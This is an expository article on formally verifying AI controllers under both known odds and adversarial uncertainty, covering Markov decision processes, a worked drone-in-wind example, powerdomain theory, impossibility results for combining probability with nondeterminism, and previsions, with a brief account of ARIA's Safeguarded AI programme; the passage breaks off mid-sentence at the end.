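# Verifying AI controllers that face both chance and adversarial uncertainty

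## Background: a controller, known odds and choices without odds

Probabilistic verification is the branch of computer science that proves how likely a system is to fail, given a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings. A controller is a deployed system that repeatedly acts on a world that also changes on its own. Examples include a drone's autopilot, the software that dispatches power on a grid, and a language model that operates a computer. A controller's policy is the rule, often a trained neural network, that maps its observations to actions.

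Some parts of the controller's environment have known odds. A sensor that drops one reading in a thousand will keep doing so at about the same rate, so a model can include that probability. Nobody has a useful probability for other parts, such as an attacker's next move or a disturbance that the engineers left out. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which is measurable, from uncertainty, which is not. Uncertainty about which probabilities apply is now called Knightian uncertainty.

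*Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) illustrates the difference with urns. A fair choice is a draw from an urn with one ball marked "true" and one marked "false". A Knightian choice is a draw from a non-empty urn with an unknown number and ratio of such balls. Each Knightian draw uses a fresh urn, so past draws give no information about the next one.

Assigning a probability of one half to the second urn would add an assumption that no observation supports. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car whose mass lies somewhere between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. The mass affects how the car responds to the engine, but without further information there is no logical ground for treating it as random. An engineer who spreads probability evenly over that range makes the same kind of unsupported assumption. The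 car also reaches slightly different speeds each time the driver applies the same force. That variation is chance, and probabilities describe it well. Weighing the car would reduce the uncertainty about its mass but not the variation in its speed. Real disturbances are often harder to classify, and engineers have to do it by judgement rather than calculation.

### Nondeterminism and the adversary

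A choice among several possibilities without probabilities is called nondeterminism. The term misleads newcomers because engineers often use "nondeterministic" to mean random. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use it in the strict sense in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* when they discuss how to model people. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable. A model can instead list behaviours that a person might show, some of them random in themselves, and the verifier must then check the safety requirement against every one of them.

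The meaning of a nondeterministic choice in a proof depends on who makes it. In *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism*, Zilberstein, Kozen and colleagues (2024) describe the demonic view, in which an adversary controls the choice and a program is correct only if its outcomes meet the requirement whatever the adversary chooses. In the angelic view, the choice favours the program. *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis* (2023) defines a calculation for each view. The demonic calculation gives a program's lowest expected payoff and the angelic one gives its highest, and the two agree when the program contains no nondeterminism. (When the quantity is the probability of a crash, the demonic value is the highest.) The angelic view fits a controller's own options before training has settled them, since the designers can pick the best, while the demonic view fits the environment's options.

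The adversary is whatever resolves the environment's nondeterminism, and the analysis assumes that it makes the worst possible choices for the controller. It need not be a person or have intentions. Wind, for example, can be modeled as an adversary because a bound that holds for the worst wind in the model also holds for every other wind in it.

### Markov decision processes and what remains of them

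The standard model with both kinds of choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, one of them initial, and a finite set of actions. For each state $s$ and each action $a$ available there, it gives a probability distribution $P(s,a)$ over the next state. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) illustrates this with a robot on a grid of six squares. In one square the robot may head east or southeast, and the model assigns no probabilities to these choices. If the robot heads east, it reaches the next square with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4.

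A rule that makes the open choices in an MDP turns it into a fully random process. The rule may use the whole history and may choose at random. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest case, a memoryless rule, which looks only at the current state. Applying it in every state produces a Markov chain, a model in which each step is random with known probabilities, so a crash has a single probability.

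Badings and colleagues list policy, scheduler, strategy and controller as names for the same mathematical object, the rule that resolves an MDP's choices. These names can be confusing because the choices may belong to the controller or to the environment. In the robot example, the robot makes the choices to reach its goal. When someone checks a finished controller, the remaining choices belong to the environment, and the analysis assumes the environment acts to cause a crash. The formulas are the same with the objective reversed, so it helps to reserve "policy" for the controller's rule and "adversary" for the environment's.

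Before training, a model with an adversary is a stochastic game, in which the controller and the adversary both make choices and some outcomes depend on chance. Training produces a policy. Putting that policy into the model removes the controller's choices and yields the induced model. If the environment contributes only chance, the induced model is a Markov chain. If the environment also has choices, the induced model is an MDP whose actions are the adversary's options. The same holds when the network outputs probabilities over actions and the software samples from them, because the sampling is another source of chance.

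Write $\sigma$ for one way of resolving the environment's choices. The worst-case probability of failure from state $s$ is then

$$p_{\max}(s) = \sup_{\sigma}\; \Pr\nolimits_{s}^{\sigma}(\text{the run reaches failure}),$$

the highest probability that any permitted adversary can bring about. To verify a controller against a limit of, say, one percent is to show that $p_{\max}$ of the initial state is at most 0.01. Kwiatkowska and colleagues distinguish this from synthesis, which looks for one good way to make the choices. Verification quantifies over all of them.

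### A drone in wind

A small example with invented numbers shows how much the treatment of the wind matters. A drone with a fixed, trained policy flies past an obstacle towards a landing site. The model has four states: approach, near-obstacle, goal and crash. The flight starts in approach and ends on reaching goal or crash. At every step the air is either calm or gusty, and given that condition, the next state is random.

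| State | Air | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| approach | calm | goal 0.9, near-obstacle 0.1 |
| approach | gust | goal 0.6, near-obstacle 0.4 |
| near-obstacle | calm | approach 0.8, crash 0.2 |
| near-obstacle | gust | approach 0.5, crash 0.5 |

The table does not list the drone's own decisions because the odds already reflect them. Retraining the network would change the odds and require redoing the calculation from the start.

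Let $x$ be the worst-case crash probability from approach and $y$ the one from near-obstacle. A drone at the goal has crash probability 0 and a drone in the crash state has 1. In each of the other two states the adversary takes whichever air gives the larger value:

$$x = \max(0.1\,y,\;\; 0.4\,y), \qquad y = \max(0.8\,x + 0.2,\;\; 0.5\,x + 0.5).$$

The first maximum is $0.4\,y$, because $y$ is not negative. In the second, the gust term exceeds the calm term by $0.3\,(1-x)$, which is never negative. A gust is therefore the worst case in both states. Substituting gives $x = 0.4\,(0.5\,x + 0.5) = 0.2\,x + 0.2$, so $0.8\,x = 0.2$ and $x = 0.25$. The value from near-obstacle is $y = 0.625$. The solution is unique because each visit to approach leads straight to the goal with probability at least 0.6, so no flight can circle forever.

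Changing the assumption about the wind changes only the coefficients. If the air is always calm, $x = 0.1\,y$ and $y = 0.8\,x + 0.2$, which gives $x = 1/46$. If a fair coin flip at each step determines whether the air is calm, averaging the odds in the table gives $x = 0.25\,y$ and $y = 0.65\,x + 0.35$, so $x$ is about 0.104.

| How the wind behaves | Crash probability from approach |
|---|---|
| always calm | 1/46, about 0.022 |
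| gusts only near the obstacle | 1/19, about 0.053 |
| fair coin toss at each step | 7/67, about 0.104 |
| gusts only on approach | 2/17, about 0.118 |
| one fair coin toss before take-off, then all calm or all gusts | 25/184, about 0.136 |
| an adversary picks (gusts at every step) | 1/4 |

In both coin-toss rows, the chance of a gust at any particular step is one half, but the crash probabilities differ by almost a third because the weather persists in only one of them. Knowing that gusts blow half the time is therefore not enough to determine the crash probability. With a limit of 0.12, the drone would pass under one reading of "half the time" and fail under the other.

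The value 0.25 covers both readings and any other pattern of switching between these two kinds of air, including wind that follows no statistical law and deliberate sabotage. An adversary would gain nothing by remembering the whole flight or choosing at random, because Kwiatkowska and colleagues state that memoryless rules without randomisation are sufficient to achieve the maximum probability of reaching a target. The drone model has only four such rules, all of which are in the table. A model with thirty states that each offer two choices would have over a billion, so model-checking tools compute the maximum without listing every rule.

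Covering the worst case makes the result pessimistic. The worst-case figure is more than eleven times the calm one, and an operator who has good wind records may reasonably find it useless. The proof also doesn't cover storms stronger than the gust in the table, because they are outside the model. The limits placed on the adversary are as much an assumption as any probability, though they are often easier to defend.

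Researchers study larger versions of this drone problem. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026), the state is six real numbers that give a drone's position and velocity. Weather records or forecasts supply a nominal distribution for the wind, but the true distribution shifts unpredictably during the flight, and there is random noise as well. The wind thus contributes both kinds of uncertainty. In *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a drone crosses a cluttered three-dimensional grid, the largest version of which measures 24 by 15 by 6 cells. Two probabilities are unknown. One is the chance that wind turns a step into a sideways drift, which lies between zero and a cap, and the other is the chance that the drone loses a level of height. The better route depends on both, because wind makes the low corridor riskier and height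 loss makes the high crossing riskier.

### Guessing a coin

The drone model assumes that the adversary sees where the drone is and chooses whether there is a gust before chance decides where the drone goes. Seeing the drone makes no difference in this case, because choosing a gust at every step requires no information. In general, what the adversary can see matters a great deal, and Zilberstein and colleagues give an example that uses a single coin.

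Someone tosses a fair coin, and the environment names a side. A match counts as failure. Suppose first that the environment must name its side before the toss. Whatever it names, the coin agrees with probability 1/2, and naming a side at random does not help, since any mixture of one half and one half is one half. Now suppose that the environment names its side after seeing the coin. It can match every time, so the worst-case probability of failure is 1. With $x$ for the coin, $y$ for the named side, and $[x=y]$ equal to 1 on a match and 0 otherwise, the two cases differ only in the order of a maximum and an average:

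$$\max_{y} \sum_{x} \tfrac12\,[x=y] = \tfrac12, \qquad\qquad \sum_{x} \tfrac12 \max_{y}\,[x=y] = 1.$$

Both versions contain the same coin and the same two options, and an informal description ("a random bit and an unknown input") would fit either. The model must therefore specify who knows what, and when. For example, suppose a drone tosses a coin to decide whether to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and an attacker can jam one side. If the attacker has to set up the jammer in advance, half the flights fail. If the attacker can wait until the drone banks, or can read the seed of its random number generator, all of them fail. A proof that assumes the first kind of attacker may be correct, but it doesn't show how the drone will fare against the second.

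### Why AI safety programmes want such models

Testing an AI system covers only some situations and gives little evidence about the rest. Dalrymple and colleagues propose giving AI systems quantitative guarantees instead. These rest on three parts: a world model that handles both Bayesian uncertainty (the kind that probabilities express) and Knightian uncertainty, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be no better than the world model. They calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a policy that provably meets its specification over $n$ steps will meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, this bound falls to about 37 percent after a thousand steps, which is one reason to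 treat doubtful parts of a model as choices without odds instead of assigning them known odds.

The largest public effort in this direction is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original programme thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), called for a proof that the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below a stated limit for every plausible initial condition of the deployment environment. Such a proof would allow for chance within each condition without requiring odds for the conditions themselves. It was to rely on a "gatekeeper", an AI-built safeguard that would let an autonomous system act only within verified bounds. The programme has since changed course because, as Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably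 acquire many of the needed skills without dedicated funding. Version 2.0 of the thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million once meant for machine learning into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. Applications start with cybersecurity, and according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page the agency dropped a planned second round on physical systems. Ammann still wants a single mathematical framework that "hosts both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty" and can describe neural controllers, among other things.

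## Powerdomains: sets of distributions, and why the two kinds of choice resist combination

A semantics assigns each program or model a mathematical object as its meaning, and computes the meaning of a whole from the meanings of its parts. The drone's flight, for example, is a sequence of steps. If each step has a meaning, and there is a rule for combining the meanings of consecutive steps, an engineer can analyse a long flight in pieces and swap one piece for another with the same meaning without redoing the rest of the analysis. For this to work, combining the meanings of three consecutive steps must give the same result whether the first two or the last two are combined first.

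Probabilistic choice, where the odds are known, and nondeterministic choice, where no odds are given, each have a good semantics. Combining them is hard because a few laws that each seem obvious impose surprisingly strong constraints when they must all hold together.

### Sets for choice, valuations for chance

A step with a free choice turns the current state into a non-empty set of possible next states. A step with chance turns it into a probability distribution over next states. Applying a second step to every possible result of the first gives a set of sets or a distribution over distributions. Flattening removes the extra layer by taking the union of the sets or the weighted average of the distributions. A step that does nothing turns a state $x$ into the set $\{x\}$ or the point distribution $\delta_x$, which puts all its weight on $x$. A construction with these two operations, flattening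 and the trivial step, is a monad if trivial steps change nothing and three layers flatten to the same result in either order. The second condition makes the grouping of steps irrelevant.

A program with a loop may never finish, so the loop is usually defined as the limit of approximations that stop after one round, two rounds and so on. An unfinished approximation returns $\bot$, "no result yet", which ranks below every real result. The sets of results then need an order too, and a powerdomain is a space of such sets with an order on it.

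*Distributing probability over nondeterminism* (Varacca and Winskel, 2006) describes the three standard powerdomains by the laws they satisfy. Here $A \cup B$ means a free choice between $A$ and $B$, and $A \sqsubseteq B$ means that $A$ ranks no higher than $B$. In all three, the order and grouping of the options do not matter, and $A \cup A = A$. They differ in how adding an option affects the ranking.

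| Powerdomain | Also called | Extra law | "Land or hang" equals | View of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoare | lower | $A \sqsubseteq A \cup B$ | land | angelic |
| Smyth | upper | $A \cup B \sqsubseteq A$ | hang | demonic |
| Plotkin | convex | none | neither | both at once |

The entries in the fourth column, for a program that either lands the drone or hangs in an endless loop, follow from the laws. Under the Hoare law, "land" ranks no higher than "land or hang". Since hanging ranks below landing, "land or hang" also ranks no higher than "land or land", which is "land". The two are therefore equal, so the possible hang makes no difference. Under the Smyth law, "land or hang" ranks no higher than "hang", which ranks lowest, so a program that may hang counts as one that always does.

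The right version depends on the question. A guarantee of safe landing is a minimum over the adversary's options, so it needs the Smyth version, in which a possible hang ruins the guarantee. The worst-case crash probability is a maximum, so it needs the Hoare version. That version ignores the hang, which is correct here because a drone that hovers forever has not crashed. The name "convex" for Plotkin's version is misleading, because it means that a set contains whatever lies between two of its members in the order, not that probabilities are mixed.

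Claire Jones and Gordon Plotkin introduced a powerdomain of valuations in 1989 to model chance. A finite valuation gives each of finitely many outcomes a non-negative weight. It is a probability distribution if the weights sum to 1, and if they sum to less, the missing weight is the probability that the computation never returns a result. One gusty step near the obstacle has the valuation $\tfrac12\,\delta_{\text{approach}} + \tfrac12\,\delta_{\text{crash}}$.

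### A coin toss that ought to do nothing

The expression $A \oplus_p B$ denotes a chance event that leads to $A$ with probability $p$ and to $B$ otherwise. One law for it is $A \oplus_p A = A$, which means that a coin toss between two copies of the same thing has no effect. Varacca and Winskel point out that this assumes nobody sees the toss. A law like this, where combining something with itself gives the same thing back, is called an idempotence law. Another is $A \cup A = A$.

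A third law connects the two kinds of choice:

$$A \oplus_p (B \cup C) = (A \oplus_p B) \cup (A \oplus_p C).$$

On the left, the adversary waits for the coin flip, then picks between $B$ and $C$ if the outcome gives it that choice. On the right, it commits to a pick before the flip. The pick matters for only one outcome of the flip, so waiting doesn't help the adversary, and the two expressions should be equal. Probability then distributes over choice, as multiplication distributes over addition.

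Now toss a coin between two copies of "$A$ or $B$":

$$A \cup B = (A \cup B) \oplus_p (A \cup B) = A \cup B \cup (A \oplus_p B) \cup (B \oplus_p A).$$

The first step uses the idempotence of the coin. The second multiplies out the brackets and simplifies $A \oplus_p A$ and $B \oplus_p B$. Only the right-hand side contains mixtures of $A$ and $B$.

In the drone model, the adversary near the obstacle can choose calm air, which gives a crash probability of 0.2 at the next step, or a gust, which gives 0.5. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin just before this choice. The coin has no effect on the drone, but an adversary that sees it can choose calm air on heads and a gust on tails, which gives a crash probability of 0.35. A set containing only the distributions for 0.2 and 0.5 does not contain the resulting distribution. Either the set must include this mixture from the start, or we must give up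 one of the laws.

Varacca and Winskel use a three-line program to show what happens if one ignores the problem. The first line sets a variable $X$ to 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss, the second sets $X$ to 0, and the third lets the adversary set $X$ to 0 or 1. Suppose a program's meaning is a plain set of distributions, and combining two programs in sequence means letting the adversary select one distribution for each state in which the second may start.

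If we join the last two lines first, the combined piece starts from $X=0$ or $X=1$, depending on the coin. The adversary can choose a final 0 for one starting state and a final 1 for the other, so the whole program can produce 0, 1 or a 50/50 mixture of the two. If we join the first two lines first, the third line always starts from $X=0$, so the adversary makes a single choice and the program can produce only 0 or 1. The program's meaning therefore depends on where the brackets go, because in the second grouping the combination rule loses the information that two different paths led to $X=0$.

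We can extend an operation on single elements to sets by applying it to every combination of their members. N. D. Gautam proved in 1957 that an equation still holds after this extension exactly when no variable occurs more than once on either side. The law $A \oplus_p A = A$ fails because $A$ occurs twice on the left. When $A$ is a set, the two occurrences can take different members, so the result can contain mixtures that $A$ lacks.

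### The impossibility theorems

The obvious way to combine sets and distributions fails, but a less obvious one might still work. Jon Beck published the general method for combining two monads in 1969. It requires a rule that swaps the two layers, which here means turning a distribution over sets into a set of distributions. The rule must be uniform, meaning that renaming the outcomes before applying it gives the same result as renaming them afterwards. If the rule also satisfies four equations, two about trivial results and two about flattening, it is a distributive law, and sets of distributions then form a monad.

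Varacca and Winskel prove that no distributive law turns valuations over finite non-empty sets into sets of valuations. They credit the idea of the proof to Plotkin. *No-Go Theorems for Distributive Laws* (Zwart and Marsden, 2022) restates this short proof for probability distributions.

Take four outcomes $a, b, c, d$ and a fair coin that decides whether the adversary may choose from $\{a,b\}$ or from $\{c,d\}$. Suppose a distributive law exists, and let $R$ be the set of distributions it returns for this situation. We now rename the outcomes in three ways.

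| Renaming | The situation becomes | The law must return | So, before renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c \to a$, $d \to b$ | $\{a,b\}$ for certain | $\{\delta_a, \delta_b\}$ | each member of $R$ uses only $a,c$ or only $b,d$ |
| $c \to b$, $d \to a$ | $\{a,b\}$ for certain | $\{\delta_a, \delta_b\}$ | each member of $R$ uses only $a,d$ or only $b,c$ |
| $b \to a$, $d \to c$ | a fair coin between $\{a\}$ and $\{c\}$ | $\{\tfrac12\delta_a + \tfrac12\delta_c\}$ | each member of $R$ uses at least two outcomes |

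Any pair from the first row shares exactly one element with any pair from the second, so the first two rows together force every member of $R$ to put all its weight on one outcome. The third row contradicts this. The proof uses only uniformity and the two equations about trivial results, so the attempt fails even without any requirement about flattening.

A distributive law is sufficient but not necessary for a combined monad, so the flattening operation might have been defined another way. Dahlqvist and Neves (2018) ruled this out in *Compositional semantics for new paradigms* by proving that sets of finite distributions, with the empty set allowed, carry no monad structure. Their result answered a question that Klaus Keimel and Plotkin had raised shortly before.

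Zwart and Marsden then worked out which features of sets and distributions make Plotkin's argument succeed. Their first theorem covers any two monads that come from operations and equations. It shows that no distributive law exists if the monad meant to end up on the outside has a commutative, idempotent binary operation, the other has an idempotent binary operation, and three further conditions hold. Those conditions limit which variables can occur in terms equal to these operations or to a single variable. Free choice and the fair coin both qualify in either role, so the theorem rules out a distributive law for all four pairings: distributions with sets in either order, sets with sets, and distributions with distributions, the last of which was a new result.

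Later theorems in the same paper cover operations with more than two inputs and work even when the order of inputs matters. The conditions cannot simply be dropped, however. Computations that read a fixed hidden setting have an idempotent operation ("behave as $x$ if the setting is 0 and as $y$ if it is 1"), but swapping $x$ and $y$ changes it, and the monad for such computations does distribute over itself. Zwart and Marsden also wanted general theorems because checking the equations by hand is so error-prone that several published distributive laws later proved wrong.

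According to *Weak Distributive Laws between Monads of Continuous Valuations and of Non-Deterministic Choice* (2024), the same argument applies to infinite spaces, where it rules out a distributive law between continuous valuations and any of the Hoare, Smyth and Plotkin powerdomains. Repeated variables also cause problems when probability is combined with programs that may run forever. In *What Monads Can and Cannot Do with a Few Extra Pages*, Møgelberg and Zwart (2023) model such programs by counting their steps, and prove that finite distributions do not distribute over this model. They recover a law by treating two computations as equal when they differ only by a finite number of steps. Their construction works for any theory in which both sides of every equation contain the same variables, as is true of the equations for probability.

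These theorems matter to anyone who wants to define the meaning of a large system by assembling standard components. They do not affect the drone's worst-case figure of 0.25, which comes from maximising over adversaries and does not require a monad.

One might also try turning the law around, so that choice distributes over probability:

$$A \cup (B \oplus_p C) = (A \cup B) \oplus_p (A \cup C).$$

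This would let the adversary see the coin before deciding whether to accept the gamble. Suppose the coin is fair, $A$ crashes with probability 0.5, $B$ always crashes and $C$ always flies safely. On the left, both options crash with probability 0.5. On the right, the adversary keeps $B$ when the coin selects it and switches to $A$ otherwise, which raises the crash probability to 0.75.

In *Mixed Powerdomains for Probability and Nondeterminism* (2016), Keimel and Plotkin show that this law, together with the idempotence of both choices, makes all probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 indistinguishable. Let $W = A \cup B$, so that $A \cup W = W$, and let $M = A \oplus_p W$. By idempotence $M = M \cup M$, and expanding $M \cup M$ with the law gives $M = M \oplus_p W$. The right-hand side contains $A$ with weight $p^2$, so when $p = 1/2$, a mixture with weight one half on $A$ equals one with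 weight a quarter. Keimel and Plotkin extend this to any two results and any two such weights, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fault would be the same as an even chance.

### Closing the set under mixtures

The most widely used repair is to add the mixtures to the set, as the algebra requires. A set $S$ of distributions is convex if, for any $d_1$ and $d_2$ in $S$ and any $p$ between 0 and 1, it also contains $p\,d_1 + (1-p)\,d_2$. A free choice between two convex sets is their union with all missing mixtures added. Near the obstacle, the drone's two distributions become a line segment with one distribution for every crash probability from 0.2 to 0.5. This set is infinite, but its two endpoints determine it.

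Keimel and Plotkin credit the Oxford Programming Research Group, particularly Carroll Morgan, Annabelle McIver and Karen Seidel, with pioneering the use of sets of distributions in this field. The Oxford work covered countable state spaces. Regina Tix and Michael Mislove independently extended the idea to the ordered spaces that programs with loops require, and Keimel and Plotkin later treated all three powerdomains in a common framework. Their "mixed powerdomains" consist of convex sets of valuations whose weights sum to at most 1.

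Convex sets satisfy all the laws above, including both idempotence laws, and Varacca and Winskel prove that finitely generated ones satisfy only the equations that follow from these laws. They also test the construction on a small programming language with assignments, coin tosses, conditionals and free choice, but no loops. A program's convex meaning is the set of distributions over final states that an adversary can produce if it may toss its own coins. With either bracketing, the three-line program's meaning is the set of all mixtures of 0 and 1.

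Adding the mixtures lets the adversary randomise, which leaves worst-case values unchanged, as it did for the drone. If $f$ is a payoff on outcomes, such as 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p\,d_1 + (1-p)\,d_2}[f] = p\,\mathbb{E}_{d_1}[f] + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_2}[f] \le \max\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{d_1}[f],\, \mathbb{E}_{d_2}[f]\bigr).$$

An average of two numbers lies between them, so the added mixtures change neither the maximum nor the minimum. The equations for the drone therefore need to compare only calm air and a gust, not the infinitely many mixtures of the two. The function that assigns to each payoff its worst-case expected value is a prevision, the subject of the next section.

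Convexity can change the answers to questions that are not about the expected value of a fixed payoff. Suppose that the adversary sets $X$ to 0 or 1, and that the program runs twice under the same choice. The runs always agree if the adversary has only the two original options, but if it can also choose the half-half mixture, they can disagree with probability one half. The variance of $X$, which is 0 under either original option, can likewise reach a quarter. A convex semantics cannot distinguish an adversary that must commit to an option from one that may randomise, so it gives the wrong answer to such questions whenever the real environment has to commit.

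This loss is small for most verification, and current tools allow it. *noDice* (2026), a system for computing probabilities in discrete programs with free choice, defines the meaning of each expression as a convex set of distributions whose weights may sum to less than 1. If an expression involves neither choice nor chance, its set contains only one distribution, which assigns probability 1 to a single value.

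### Keeping the branches apart

Varacca and Winskel prefer to give up the law that a coin toss between two identical options is equivalent to that option. They replace distributions with indexed valuations, which are lists of weighted outcomes in which the same outcome may occur several times. For example, a list with two entries for 0, each with weight 1/2, differs from a list with a single entry for 0 with weight 1. The names of the entries do not matter, only their number, outcomes and weights. Varacca and Winskel interpret each entry as a separate computation and its outcome as what an observer sees at the end.

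They delete one equation, $(p+q)A = pA \oplus qA$, which merges two weighted copies of the same thing. In every remaining equation for chance, each variable occurs at most once on each side. By Gautam's theorem, these equations still hold when the operations are extended to sets, so a distributive law exists. The law takes a weighted list of sets and returns every list formed by picking one member from each set and keeping the weights. For example, a fair coin between $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$ gives four lists, one for each pair of picks.

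This also fixes the three-line program. After the second line, the list contains 0 twice, once for each side of the coin, so the adversary can treat the two entries differently. Both bracketings then give the same three results: 0 on both branches, 1 on both, or one of each. Varacca and Winskel prove that in their small language these lists correspond exactly to adversaries that remember the path so far and never randomise.

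The drawback is that harmless changes to a program alter its meaning. If a controller draws a random number and ignores it, deleting the draw shortens the list, so the old and new versions do not count as equal. Yet no test of their outputs could distinguish them as long as the adversary cannot see the draw. Programmers and compilers routinely rely on such equalities to simplify code. But an adversary that can see the draw does gain something from it, and indexed valuations record that.

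### Weakening the distributive law

A more recent approach leaves sets and distributions as they are and relaxes Beck's conditions. Goy and Petrişan (2020), in *Combining probabilistic and non-deterministic choice via weak distributive laws*, keep three of the four equations and drop the one about trivial chance. That equation requires a set that arises with certainty to turn into the point distributions on its members, and the first two rows of Plotkin's argument depend on it. Their follow-up paper, *Combining Weak Distributive Laws* (2020), gives the resulting rule explicitly. If the set $A_i$ arises with probability $p_i$, the rule returns

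$$\Bigl\{\, \sum_i p_i\,\varphi_i \;:\; \varphi_i \text{ is a distribution on } A_i \,\Bigr\}.$$

The adversary may randomise within whichever set it receives. If $\{a,b\}$ arises with certainty, the rule returns every mixture of $a$ and $b$, whereas a full distributive law would have to return only $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$. This removes Plotkin's contradiction. The first renaming turns the coin flip between $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$ into the certain set $\{a,b\}$, and applying the rule before or after the renaming gives all mixtures of $a$ and $b$.

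The resulting monad is again the convex sets of distributions. The weak law adds no new semantics, but it shows that the convex construction is not arbitrary, because the law is the only one of its kind that respects inclusion between sets. It also helps justify a shortcut for proving that two probabilistic systems behave alike, which checks fewer pairs of states and fills in the rest by taking mixtures. Earlier authors had to justify this shortcut directly, but Goy and Petrişan derive it from a general theorem. *Traces via Strategies in Two-Player Games* (2025) uses the same weak law as part of a theory of games.

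The guarantees are weaker than Beck's. The combined monad contains only the convex sets, so it is not simply one construction applied after the other, and Goy and Petrişan expect that the usual theorem for adding a third monad does not carry over. *Monotone weak distributive laws over the lifted powerset monad* (2025) constructs a weak law for probability and choice on compact Hausdorff spaces, which include every closed and bounded region of ordinary space, but proves that in many other settings no such law respects the order.

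### Infinite state spaces

With finitely many states and options, every maximum and minimum exists, and the value of every loop is the limit of its finite approximations. Both can fail when the set of options is infinite. Suppose the adversary may delay the drone's landing by any whole number of steps. The drone lands whatever number the adversary picks, so the guaranteed probability of landing is 1. A semantics that builds up the loop from approximations instead computes the guaranteed probability of landing within $k$ steps and takes the limit as $k$ grows. This probability is 0 for every $k$, because the adversary can pick a longer delay, so the limit is also 0.

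The Smyth version avoids the discrepancy by requiring its sets to be compact. Roughly, a compact set contains the limits of its members, as every finite set does. The set of all finite delays is not compact, because longer and longer delays approach an endless one that is not in the set. Adding the endless delay makes the true answer 0 as well. Keimel and Plotkin use compactness to show that the expected payoff attains a minimum over the set, and that when a payoff is the limit of an increasing sequence of simpler ones, its minimum is the limit of their minimums.

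Adding limits needs more care than adding mixtures. Suppose the wind can push a drone to any positive distance from a wall, and a crash means a distance of exactly zero. No permitted wind causes a crash, but the limit of ever smaller distances is zero, which counts as a crash. If the semantics adds that limit, the worst-case crash probability jumps from 0 to 1. The theory therefore admits only payoffs that are continuous in a suitable sense, which rules out such jumps. An engineer can meet this condition by treating any distance below some small margin as a crash.

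Keimel and Plotkin prove that their lower and upper mixed powerdomains work over every domain, meaning an ordered space in which simpler approximations determine each element. The version that tracks best and worst cases together also requires the domain to be coherent. For ordinary topological spaces, the 2024 paper on continuous valuations constructs weak distributive laws for nearly all combinations of the standard monads for choice and chance, and describes each resulting monad. Its sequel, *Distributing Retractions, Weak Distributive Laws and Applications to Monads of Hyperspaces* (2025), gives an easier proof, which starts from the desired monad, such as a monad of previsions, and shows that the two original monads fit inside it in the right way.

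## Previsions and program logics: computing with worst-case expectations

A convex set of distributions usually has infinitely many members, which makes it hard to handle on a computer. But engineers usually need only the highest or lowest expected value of a quantity over the set, and a prevision records these values for every such quantity.

### The worst case as a function of the payoff

A payoff $h$ gives each outcome a non-negative number, such as 1 for a crash and 0 for anything else, or the cost of repairs. A set $S$ of distributions then yields two previsions:

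$$F^-(h) = \inf_{d \in S} \mathbb{E}_d[h], \qquad\qquad F^+(h) = \sup_{d \in S} \mathbb{E}_d[h].$$

$F^-$ is the demonic prevision and $F^+$ is the angelic one. For a payoff that measures harm, such as the drone's crash probability, the worst case is $F^+$, so most formulas below use the supremum.

The equations for the drone already contained previsions. Near the obstacle,

$$F^+(h) = \max\bigl(0.8\,h(\text{approach}) + 0.2\,h(\text{crash}),\;\; 0.5\,h(\text{approach}) + 0.5\,h(\text{crash})\bigr),$$

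and taking $h$ to be the worst-case crash probability from each state gives the earlier equation for $y$.

*Isomorphism Theorems between Models of Mixed Choice (Revised)* (Goubault-Larrecq, 2025) defines previsions by the laws they satisfy, without mentioning a set. Multiplying a payoff by a non-negative number multiplies its value by the same number. Raising a payoff never lowers its value, and the value of a limit of rising payoffs is the limit of their values. The law for sums of payoffs depends on the kind of choice.

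| What the prevision describes | Law for sums | Name |
|---|---|---|
| demonic choice and chance | $F(h+h') \ge F(h) + F(h')$ | superlinear |
| angelic choice and chance | $F(h+h') \le F(h) + F(h')$ | sublinear |
| chance alone | $F(h+h') = F(h) + F(h')$ | linear |

The inequalities arise because the adversary must choose one distribution for the whole sum, but can choose a different one for each term when the terms are evaluated separately. Near the obstacle, let $h$ be 1 if the drone crashes and 0 otherwise, and let $h'$ be 1 if it returns to approach and 0 otherwise. The lowest expected value of $h$ is 0.2, in calm air, and the lowest of $h'$ is 0.5, in a gust. These add up to 0.7, while the highest values, 0.5 and 0.8, add up to 1.3. But the drone always does one or the other, so the expected value of $h + h'$ is exactly 1 in any wind. If the adversary had only one option, both inequalities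 would become equalities and $F$ would be an ordinary expected value.

Statisticians had this idea before computer scientists did. In Peter Walley's 1991 theory of imprecise probability, the lower prevision of a gamble is the highest price a person is willing to pay for it. Someone who would pay 0.2 for a ticket on $h$ and 0.5 for a ticket on $h'$ ought to pay at least 0.7 for the pair, which is the superlinear law. Goubault-Larrecq's *De Groot Duality and Models of Choice* (2009) presents the previsions of computer science as an elaboration of Walley's. However, Walley's lower previsions are superlinear, whereas Goubault-Larrecq calls superlinear previsions "upper" and sublinear ones "lower", after the lower powerdomain.

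Walley allows negative payoffs, so he can get the highest value of $h$ from the lowest value of $-h$, and one function is enough. With non-negative payoffs only, a semantics that tracks both extremes keeps a pair $(F^-, F^+)$, which Goubault-Larrecq calls a fork. The two halves must fit together:

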